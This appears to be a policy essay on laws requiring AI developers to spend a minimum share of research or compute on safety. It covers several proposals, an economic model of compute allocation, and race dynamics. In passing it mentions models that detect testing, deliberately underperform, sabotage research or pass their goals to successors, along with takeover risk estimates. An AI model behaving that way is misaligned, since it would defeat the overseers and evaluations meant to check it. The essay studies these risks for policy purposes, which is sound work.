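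The federal bills now under discussion would not, as reported, set a safety budget either. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would make government reviews mandatory before release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to outlaw superintelligent AI. A ban would remove a reason for some capability spending but leave the rest of the budget to the company.

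A federal law could also weaken the states' rules. A draft bill from Anthropic, which leaked in the autumn, would have overridden much state law, and Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. In his essay, he says he wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. If Congress overrode state law before 2028 without requiring its own audits, the audits Illinois requires might never begin.

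### Judging results or judging spending

Lawmakers have good reasons to judge developers on results rather than spending. The public needs models that behave safely, and a large budget doesn't guarantee that. A spending rule would also penalise a developer that found a cheaper way to do the same work, for example by halving the compute its monitors need. And some failures have little to do with the size of the budget. Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers missed some contractors' use of its models for eleven months. An auditor could have found the gap by checking where the classifiers were running, but almost certainly not by checking the safety budget.

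However, results are a poor guide to research on models that don't exist yet. Nobody can test today whether a method for supervising a far more capable system will work, so a manager can cut the project without failing an audit of results. Tests of existing models can also mislead if a model can tell that it is being tested. Spending can be measured much earlier. Before the Superalignment team was disbanded, a yearly figure for long-term safety compute would have shown that it was short of chips, which even a perfect safety test of GPT-4o would not have revealed.

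Liability law also holds developers responsible for results, and lawsuits could reveal what they spent on safety. Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI legislation. After a serious accident, the victims' lawyers would probably ask for the safety team's budget and any funding requests that managers had refused. That gives a careful company some reason to fund those requests, but the figures would become available only after the harm, and perhaps only in a sealed court file.

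Results seem the better standard for safeguards on models already in use. Research may take years to produce results, so published spending seems a better standard for it. Lawmakers could require developers to publish that spending without first choosing a percentage they must spend. Illinois could do this by adding audited figures for safety staff and compute to the frameworks due in 2028. If legislators later wanted to set a minimum, they would know what developers already spend.

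## Proposals for a minimum share of spending on safety

Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, has written the Frontier AI Safety Act, which would require major developers to devote a minimum percentage of their research to safety, publicly report those investments and undergo independent verification, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). KALW did not give the percentage. Experts have been proposing numbers since 2023, though some would prefer not to set one.

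### A third of the R&D budget

In October 2023, a week before the first international summit on AI safety, 24 experts called for a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, TIME reported. They included Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to put "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" into a list of research problems and into making AI safe and its use ethical. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

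One proposal for a minimum of one third described that share as "comparable to" funding for AI capabilities, although a developer that gave safety exactly a third could spend twice as much on capabilities. The Logic reported that Bengio and Hinton had previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one.

Bengio and colleagues based their proposed minimum of one-third on the argument that the existing effort was far too small, not on an estimate of what the research would cost. They cited an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and argued that safety problems would probably not go away as models improved. A developer can make a model more capable by training a bigger one, but a bigger model is harder to interpret and better at exploiting gaps in its supervision. Without better methods, a careful developer has to either risk building an unsafe system or fall behind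 rivals who take that risk. They also thought that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. These are good reasons for a large increase, but they would support a minimum of a fifth or a half equally well.

Their broad list of problems includes supervising models that produce convincing falsehoods, finding out how models work inside, reducing bias, and defending against cyberattacks and influence operations. The third is a share of the budget, so salaries count as well as chips. If Anthropic had applied the one-third share to compute alone, safety would have received about $2 billion of the estimated $5.93 billion that the company spent on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is more than five times the $356 million implied by its own 6% estimate.

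Bengio and colleagues also wanted developers to make "if-then" commitments, which name the safeguards a company will adopt if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. Developers have been much more willing to make these commitments than to promise a share of their budgets. Sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul summit to set risk thresholds, in the same month that *Science* published the paper.

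Lawmakers have mostly left out a minimum share for safety too. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarizes Anthropic's draft federal bill and lists testing, safety plans, public reports and outside evaluators, but no spending requirement. The policy framework behind the bill would cover developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research spending exceeds $1 billion. Regulators might therefore have to determine a developer's total research spending without asking how much went to safety. In February, Bengio told Transformer (*Yoshua Bengio*, 2026) that capabilities were still advancing much faster than the means of managing their risks.

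### Minimum shares of compute

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. In August, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*. The group spent most of a week on its proposals and calls them tentative.

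Under its compute rules, a developer would have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The 70% minimum is meant to slow capability research while letting the company keep earning money. The table shows what this rule and the one-third proposal would have meant for Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, not counting staff.

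| Billions of dollars | Customers | Safety research | Capability research and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, estimated | 3.02 (34%) | 0.36 (4%) | 5.57 (62%) |
| A third of R&D compute for safety | 3.02 (34%) | 1.98 (22%) | 3.95 (44%) |
| AI Futures Project's minimums | 6.27 (70%) | 2.24 (25%) | 0.45 (5%) |

The AI Futures Project's proposal would cut capability research and internal use by more than 90%, with nearly two-thirds of the freed compute going to customers. The group models these minimums as starting once companies fully automate software engineering, which its members expect, by their median forecasts, between 2027 and 2030. For now it recommends a pilot with a safety minimum of roughly 5–20%. A 5% minimum would have required Anthropic to spend $448 million, only about a quarter more than its estimated safety compute, and to publish the work.

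A developer could get around a minimum share of compute for serving customers by selling access to an outside firm that uses the models to generate training data, then buying the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban developers from buying AI-generated data and from training on customers' data. Auditors with the same access as privileged employees would check that compute reported as serving customers was used for that purpose. If the penalties were harsh enough, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient.

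Auditors would check compliance with the safety minimum mainly by looking at what a developer published. The developer would have to publish the results of every job it ran on the compute it counted toward the minimum. It would also have to publish all the code, with approved exceptions such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for permission to withhold more, but the auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability advance was published. A developer could also meet the minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

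The group thinks the US government could impose pacing rules immediately, with almost no preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post doubted this, because no existing federal statute explicitly mentions compute allocation. The commenter thought the government would have to rely on emergency economic powers, which the Supreme Court has recently read narrowly, or on the Defense Production Act, which nobody has used to pace a technology. Congress might therefore have to act first, and the group accepts that some of its proposals may need congressional approval.

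### Older models and a ceiling on risk

As an alternative to the compute minimums, the AI Futures Project would let developers use AI in AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. If a developer finished a new model every six weeks, its researchers would have to use a model about six generations old. The public would probably get each model before the company could use it to build new ones. The delay would also postpone when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

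Auditors would decide whether what a model was doing counted as AI research. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game, in which case safety researchers would also lose the best AI assistants. Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days is much shorter, and he would exempt safety work from the start.

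The group would prefer a ceiling on risk if regulators could carry it out well. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations would cause an existential catastrophe over a given future period. Regulators would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay below the ceiling. A company could then move faster by making a strong case that it was safe, or lower its risk by switching to a slower but safer method.

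The group suggests limiting each company's risk of causing an AI takeover to about 1% a month. In its example, racing at full speed brings a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, and a good system of safety cases reduces this to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month, the total would reach 40% after 17 months, roughly as long as the group assumes the dangerous period would last at full speed. If slowing down stretched the period to 30 months, a 1% limit would allow a total risk of 60%, and the limit would have to fall below 0.6% to keep the total at 40%. The group itself calls 1% enormously high, since US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

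The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the ceiling may not give companies enough reason to fund long-term safety work, because assessors would look at risk in the near future. A company could lower that risk by withdrawing a model or adding monitors, without funding research on later models. The ceiling would also depend on the assessors' judgement, which companies would lobby to influence and a government could use against a company it disliked.

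### Thresholds instead of shares

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, accepts that automating AI research could be dangerous but doesn't propose a minimum share for safety. Its August report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), recommends first identifying which automated research is likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for it. The government would encourage a company to move chips and staff to other work only if the company crossed a threshold. That work could include serving customers, developing new applications, making models safer, or helping society withstand attacks and accidents.

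Since any of these uses would count, a company could give all the freed compute to customers and none to safety. This might reduce the immediate danger, but the company would know no more about controlling its models when it wanted to resume. The AI Futures Project avoids this by setting a separate minimum for safety.

The Institute for Progress has only sketched incentives for safety spending. It wants CAISI, the American testing centre, to write guidelines on how to divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment, and how to move researchers and compute without ruining the companies. It also wants the centre to be able to sign contracts with developers, for example to subsidise compute for their alignment teams. For this and other work it recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year, three times what the administration requested for 2027.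 Unlike a legal minimum, a subsidy would make safety compute cheaper for a manager to approve.

The possible thresholds, which are only illustrations, include models improving faster than a set rate, an AI system that can efficiently break a widely used form of encryption, and misbehaviour that causes more than a given amount of harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues do not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines yet, and they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI research would outweigh the drawbacks. They want developers to voluntarily publish how they divide their compute. Because publication would not be legally required, the government could encourage a company to move resources without knowing how the company was using them.

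### Relabelling capability work

The one-third share would be the easiest of the three proposals to meet by relabelling existing work, because it covers so much, including ethical use. A developer could count much of the ordinary work of making a chatbot reliable and polite. Narrowing the definition would help, and Becker's bill would add independent verification, but auditors would still have to judge dual-use projects.

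The AI Futures Project would make it unprofitable to relabel capability work as safety work, instead of trying to detect the relabelling. A company that used its safety compute to improve its models would have to publish the improvement, and its competitors would benefit without paying for the chips. The group would start the minimum at about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if companies effectively spent all of it on capability, and raise it to about 25% if the publications contained real safety progress.

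Requiring publication is a clever answer, but it has drawbacks. To protect their secrets, companies might leave their newest models and methods out of published safety research, which would make it less useful for the systems that matter most. The group acknowledges this trade-off. Some findings could also help attackers. Publication discourages companies from passing off capability research as safety work, but they could still fill their quotas with large, dull experiments that helped nobody. To prevent that, regulators would have to read the results and judge their quality, which is part of the judgement the rule was meant to avoid.

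The Institute for Progress's proposal avoids some of the difficulty of distinguishing safety work from capability work, because developers could move compute to serving customers, which outsiders can more easily distinguish from training. Training tends to draw power in large, coordinated peaks, while serving customers draws it more evenly, so an electricity meter might help if the developer didn't disguise its work. But Fist and colleagues think a rule that allowed reinforcement learning only for improving alignment "may be impossible to verify in principle".

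### Too few researchers

A much larger safety budget may be hard to spend well. Anthropic's estimated safety compute for the first half of 2026 was about $3 million for each of the 119 safety staff Glass.ai counted there. If safety research had received 25% of the company's compute, the figure would have been nearly $19 million. Anthropic disputes the count, but compute per person would rise about sixfold for any fixed number of staff. Teams with more compute than good ideas for using it would probably run larger versions of familiar experiments.

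The AI Futures Project's low starting point would give companies time to hire, and donating some of the compute would let outside researchers use it. Bengio and colleagues suggested that public funders offer prizes and promise in advance to buy successful safety technology, which could attract people outside the large developers. Companies can also move their own staff, as Anthropic did with about 150 product engineers in April, though a good engineer may need months to become useful in alignment research. Some safety work, such as monitoring, mainly requires chips rather than staff.

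AI agents might also do much of the research. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time. This was a single project with a measurable result, which many safety questions lack. Agents could still use compute that a small team can't, provided that people can check their work. The AI Futures Project worries about whether people can do this, since a sufficiently capable model could sabotage the research it was assigned.

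Having few safety researchers is no reason to give them too little compute, since even a team as small as OpenAI's Superalignment group could run short despite the 2023 pledge of 20%. A company could start by granting its existing safety researchers' compute requests and publishing how much it refuses, if any.

### Competitors who don't comply

If only one developer spent a third of its research budget on safety, it would fall behind less careful rivals. A US law requiring all developers to do so would remove much of this disadvantage among American companies, but it wouldn't apply to a Chinese developer with no business in the United States.

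Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that required safety tests might cost a company $25 million, adding about a thousandth to the $25–75 billion cost of training a future model. This supports the view that safety is cheap if the requirement is testing, but not if it is a third of the R&D budget, which would cost hundreds of times more.

The AI Futures Project argues that America can accept slower progress for a while. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn much from American models and methods. Poor security strengthens the argument, since a company that races ahead may have its best model stolen. If China came close to dominance, the group would let American companies speed up again. That exception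 would give companies their strongest case for dropping a safety minimum when competition was fiercest.

The Institute for Progress puts the lead at about eight months and calls even that fragile. It proposes extending the lead with tighter export controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and developing ways for countries to verify each other's promises. It insists that no policy should systematically disadvantage more cautious companies or countries. A large minimum share of spending on safety in one country would probably violate that condition, though a small one might not.

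How much a minimum share reduces a developer's competitiveness also depends on which other use of compute is cut. Moving chips from serving customers to safety research reduces revenue but doesn't directly slow capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* analyses that choice formally.

### The same percentage for every model

A fixed percentage does not depend on how dangerous a model is. A developer would have to spend the same share on safety for a model that writes slightly better advertisements as for one that can break into power stations. The AI Futures Project makes this objection to its own compute minimums. Most of the extra time from the minimums would come while models were still relatively weak, but the group most wants to slow down late in AI development, when mistakes are worse and models are better at helping with safety research.

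Regulators could raise the minimum as models improve. The group suggests measuring capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and including some private tests to make the measure harder to game. A company might still train a model to do badly on purpose. To detect this, auditors could train the model further on the tested tasks to see how well it can do, and use AI to search the company's research records for signs of deception.

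The Institute for Progress's approach depends entirely on how dangerous models are, so a developer with harmless models would face no pressure to move resources to safety. But much safety research takes longer than a threshold would allow. Suppose a method for supervising a new kind of model takes two years to develop, and a developer crosses the threshold six months before it plans to use such a model. Moving half its chips to safety that day might not produce the method in time. Bengio and colleagues therefore wanted both a large research budget now and strict requirements that take effect automatically at capability milestones.

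A minimum smaller than a third might work better with thresholds. A developer could reserve 5% of its compute for published safety research at all times, and more once a model crossed a threshold, so that researchers were already at work when the danger grew. The AI Futures Project's pilot is close to this, but the group gives no schedule linking the percentage to a model's measured abilities. Regulators would also need to decide in advance how much the percentage should rise, because a company that had just crossed a threshold would have an incentive to dispute it.

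## An economic model of where extra safety compute should come from

A law that raised safety's share of compute would take compute from serving customers or from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares these two sources. Which one is better depends mostly on how much compute goes to research at the start, and on how much of that compute customers could use once it was no longer needed for research.

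The paper is a November 2026 preprint. Its catastrophe risks are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. They are useful for comparing policies, but they don't predict what any policy would achieve.

### One developer and two limits

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A single developer puts 50% of its compute into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. At those shares, which Gan calls full speed, the period lasts 18 months, as in the AI Futures Project's example. The developer's total compute doubles every six months whatever it does, so a constant share is a growing amount of compute.

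In the model, a regulator can move compute into safety to reduce the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. But it cannot cut the services customers would otherwise receive over the period by more than 11.5%, or delay any level of capability by more than 12 months. The 12-month limit represents a rival that needs about a year to catch up.

Gan measures services with an index, not in dollars, and assumes that their value rises with the square root of customers' compute. Customers with four times the chips would get twice the value, so losing their first chips reduces that value less than losing later ones. The regulator can therefore cut their compute by 22%, from 45% to about 35% of the total, before they lose 11.5% of the value of their services. The ten percentage points taken from customers can go to safety.

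### Progress, knowledge and danger

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. It grows at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(x × K)

where x is the share of compute used for capability research, K is total compute, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. This productivity rises tenfold over the period because better models help build their successors. The square root means that a developer with half the research compute still works at 71% of the speed.

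Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S:

dS/dt = σ × (½ + ½ × √(s ÷ 5%))

Here s is safety's share of compute, and σ is the knowledge gained each month when that share is 5%. Gan sets σ at 0.086. Half of the learning, such as lessons from watching models in use, needs no dedicated compute, and the other half has diminishing returns to compute. Nearly tripling safety's share, from 5% to 14.8%, speeds up learning by only about 36%.

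The hazard, λ, is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe threatens:

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use, which builds up every month. The term k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, which builds up with each gain in capability. Knowledge reduces both, and each additional 0.69 units of it halves the hazard from then on. If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

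A developer that slows down has more time to learn before it reaches each dangerous level, but it also spends more months exposed at that level. In Gan's baseline, the extra learning outweighs the extra exposure, but the exposure would matter more if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

### Why half the research compute costs only four months

If a developer halves its research share while its total compute stays the same, it works at 71% of its former speed. An 18-month programme should then take about 25.5 months, finishing 7.5 months late.

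But compute doubles every six months, so research speed, which grows with the square root of compute, doubles every twelve at a fixed share and a given capability. In suitable units, a full-speed developer has done 2^(t/12) − 1 units of research by month t, or 1.83 units by month 18. A developer with half the research compute works at 71% of that speed throughout, so it finishes when a full-speed developer would have done 1.83 × √2, or 2.59 units. Solving 2^(t/12) − 1 = 2.59 gives 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months. The slowed developer does more of the work later, when it has more chips.

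Deeper cuts still cause long delays. Under the AI Futures Project's rules, research would get at most 5% of compute. By the same calculation, the period would then last about 33 months, 15 months longer than at full speed, and the developer would miss Gan's deadline.

### Customers or research

The progress equation includes research compute but not customers' compute, so if the regulator takes chips only from customers, every model arrives on the same date as it otherwise would. Customers get less service for 18 months, and afterwards they get the same service they would have had anyway.

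Taking chips from research doesn't reduce customers' share, but it delays every later model. Customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that research would have released at the end of the period. The delay in releasing that compute hurts customers a great deal if they could have used it, and little otherwise.

Gan finds the break-even point by asking whether one more percentage point of compute for safety should come from research or from customers, when research has 50%, safety 14.8% and customers 35.2%. The steps are easier to follow if the value of the services customers would lose by giving up that point is set at 100.

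1. Taking the point from research removes 25% more hazard than taking it from customers, because safety researchers also gain time. The regulator should therefore accept a loss of services of up to 125.
2. The cut to research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months, or about three days. Waiting for better models along the way costs customers 75, which leaves just under 50.
3. During those last three days customers still get the slowed developer's service, worth 144, instead of the better service they would have had once the period was over. If the loss is to stay under 50, the later service can be at most 34.3% better.
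4. Since value rises with the square root of compute, service that is 34.3% better takes 1.343², or 1.80, times as much compute. Customers had 35.2%, so the break-even share is 63.5%.

In Gan's model, research is the better source of extra safety compute if customers would receive less than 63.5% of all compute after the takeoff period, and customers are the better source if they would receive more. The table shows Gan's two anchor cases and the break-even case between them.

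| Source of the extra point | Customers' share after the period | Services lost | Hazard removed | Hazard removed per 100 units lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | any | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Research | 45% | 94 | 125 | 133 |
| Research | 63.5% | 125 | 125 | 100 |
| Research | 95% | 168 | 125 | 74 |

At 95%, customers can use all the compute that capability research gives up, while at 45% they can use none of it, perhaps because the chips suit training better than serving. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* points out that Anthropic's S-1 contains support for either case. The company can direct its shared pool of compute to different uses, but it warns that if its needs change, it may be left with leased equipment that suits them poorly.

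### How much safety, and when

If the regulator takes the extra compute only from customers and keeps the shares constant, safety gets about 14.8% of compute and the assumed risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58%. Giving safety a larger share early on lowers the risk further, with no greater loss to customers. If safety gets 25.8% until the developer is three-tenths of the way up the capability scale and 5% after that, the risk falls to about 52%. A twelve-step schedule that starts safety at more than a third of all compute and lowers it to 5% by the middle of the scale cuts the risk to about 51%.

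"Early" here covers most of the period, because progress accelerates. A full-speed developer reaches three-tenths of the scale after about 12 months and the middle after about 15. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the hazard lies in the second half of the scale, which the developer crosses in the last three months. The schedule therefore puts most of the extra safety research before the most dangerous stretch. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early. By month 18 the developer has eight times as many chips and much better models to run on them, so a percentage point of compute is worth far more to customers than at the start.

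Gan's case for spending early relies on the debatable assumption that learning depends on safety's share of compute, not on the number of chips. Under this assumption, a team with a third of the compute in the first month learns as fast as a team with a third in the last month, even though the later team has eight times as many chips. Gan shows in an extension that if half of the learning instead rose with the square root of the number of chips, the growth of compute would no longer favour early spending. Knowledge gained early would still have more danger left to reduce.

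Safety research could also become more productive over time. Gan calculates that it would have to become at least 3.2 times as productive over the period before it made sense to raise safety's compute relative to customers'. That is plausible if AI systems take over much of the research, as OpenAI's Superalignment team hoped.

Within the 11.5% limit, when safety compute is added matters more than where it comes from. The twelve-step schedule lowers the risk by 6.7 percentage points compared with constant shares. Letting the regulator cut research as well lowers it by at most another 0.9 points. The source becomes important when customers can be asked to give up more. The table shows the risk under the best twelve-step schedules Gan found.

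| Limit on lost services | Only customers give up compute | Research may give some up, and customers can use it later | Research may give some up, and customers can't use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

As customers lose more chips, the loss from each further chip grows, so the break-even share rises. At a limit of 30.2%, customers are left with 22% of compute. Above that limit, taking chips from research causes a smaller loss, even if customers could use all the compute research would release.

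### What Anthropic's accounts imply

The model's developer starts with half its compute in research. Gan also varies that starting share, and finds that above 64%, research is the better source of extra safety compute regardless of how much compute customers could use later. Taking one percentage point from research is a proportionally smaller cut when research has 65% of the compute than when it has 50%, so it causes less delay. Customers also start with less, so each point taken from them matters more.

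Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from slowing capability work, since at least 73% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Anthropic is short of capacity and could presumably sell more service, so if it keeps chips for research, it seems to value the research above the lost sales. Part of that value is staying ahead of rivals, which benefits Anthropic much more than the public, so a regulator concerned about catastrophe would have reason to reduce the research.

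The accounts are weaker evidence for this than the 73% figure makes them appear. Excluding free users and safety research lowers the figure to between about 62% and 69%, depending on what free access cost. Gan's dividing line of 64% falls within that range, and some of the remaining internal use was not research.

Even at 62%, the model puts the break-even share close to 90%, so customers would be the cheaper source only if they could use nearly all the compute freed from research. Research is therefore probably still the cheaper source for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, though a company with unmet demand might just be able to sell that much. The cheaper source may differ for other developers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025 went to research and development. At that share, customers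 would be the cheaper source if they could use the freed compute.

Changing Gan's assumption about the value of services can also reverse the answer. If their value rises with the fourth root of compute instead of the square root, customers lose more with each chip taken, and research is always the cheaper source at the 11.5% limit. If it rises almost in proportion to compute, customers are always the cheaper source. Short-run estimates of how buyers respond to prices suggest the first case, but may not hold over the years a safety programme would last.

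### How far to trust the numbers

In an example from the AI Futures Project, a system of safety cases cuts the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this system as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be to produce that drop. The model therefore assumes that a year of safety work helps a great deal, and its finding that safety compute is valuable partly follows from that assumption.

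Gan tests the belief by making safety research a quarter as productive while leaving the dangers unchanged. The risk at full speed is then 97.9%, and nearly tripling safety's compute lowers it only to 96.8%. The starting risk matters much less for the choice of source. If full speed carried a 25% risk, taking the extra safety compute from customers would cut it to about 16% with constant shares, or 14% with early spending, and the break-even share would still be 63.5%.

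A regulator would also have to choose before knowing which assumptions were right. Gan runs 13 versions of how safety research might work and looks for one fixed split that does reasonably well in all of them. When safety work does not advance capability, the fixed split comes within 0.3 percentage points of the best choice for each version. When safety work also speeds up capability research, it can fall 5 to 8 points short. Such work delays models less, so a regulator who had known about this effect could have chosen more safety compute. Learning how much safety research is dual-use would therefore help the regulator more than learning how productive it is.

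For simplicity, Gan assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period, that compute purchases don't fall when revenue does, and that the developer follows the regulator's instructions without trying to evade them. Gan searched a limited set of schedules, so better ones may exist. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulation code, and reports having checked all of its output, though other economists may still find errors.

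### When rivals respond

The model's biggest simplification is that only one developer makes choices. In a race, a developer that has to spend more on safety also considers what its competitors will do.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let competing developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning, but a disaster hurts everyone. It can also make safety harder to achieve, an effect known as the safety tax. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

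s = A × (safety compute)^α × (performance)^(−θ)

and performance itself grows with the compute spent on it, raised to the power β. The larger θ is, the heavier the safety tax.

Suppose α and β are both ½, and a developer doubles its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 2, its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 29%, because the added risk from better performance outweighs the benefit of the extra safety spending. If θ is ½, the odds rise by 19%. Among identical developers, more expensive compute therefore makes a safe outcome more likely only when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. A government that makes chips cheaper for everyone could raise or lower the risk, depending on θ, which nobody has measured well.

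Subsidising one developer's compute can also reduce safety. A large enough discount can put a developer so far ahead that it no longer needs to hurry, and the risk of disaster becomes very small. A modest discount can increase the risk. Subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often lowers safety, while subsidising a much more careful one usually raises it. Jensen and colleagues got these results by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, not by proving them in general. They modelled discounts on all of a developer's compute and did not test the Institute for Progress's idea of subsidising compute for alignment teams alone.

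Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, look at the number of competitors instead. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms together put more into speed and less into safety. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off once artificial general intelligence is reached. Giving every firm more resources always makes artificial general intelligence arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers existential risk depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Consolidation, limits on resources and ways for firms to commit themselves can each help in some circumstances.

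*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to testing a minimum share for safety. Three developers with the technology described above compete for a commercial prize, and each takes into account only a third of the danger its own speed adds. Gan sets the value of arriving early so that all three choose to put 50% of their compute into research, which again produces a 75% risk.

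When a regulator makes all three developers spend 25% of their compute on safety, they also raise research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The risk falls to 53.6%. By the model's equations, it would have fallen to about 46% if they had kept research at 50%, so racing cancels roughly a quarter of the benefit. The minimum still helps a good deal, but the developers take the compute for both safety and faster research from customers.

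The model exaggerates this response because its developers get nothing from serving customers, whereas a real company needs the revenue to pay for its chips. The exact numbers also seem to deserve little weight, because they change sharply with the number of developers. With two developers instead of three, each puts 11% into research, and with four, each puts in 95%. But the direction of the response fits what Anthropic has done, since it caps customers' usage while spending most of its compute budget on other things.

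Restraint by one developer lowers the risk much less than a rule for all three. If one cuts its research almost to zero, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk is 57%. If all three make the same cut, the risk is 6%, although the takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18. The White House Accord would not slow this race, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

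Gan finds one other way to remove the incentive to race. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. Developers would need to publish far more than the AI Futures Project proposes, and foreign competitors could read the findings too.

A law that sets only a minimum share of compute for safety lets developers decide what to cut, and in a race they have good reason to cut service to customers first. If a regulator wants the compute to come from capability research, it also has to limit that research directly. The AI Futures Project's rules would do this by reserving 70% of compute for customers.
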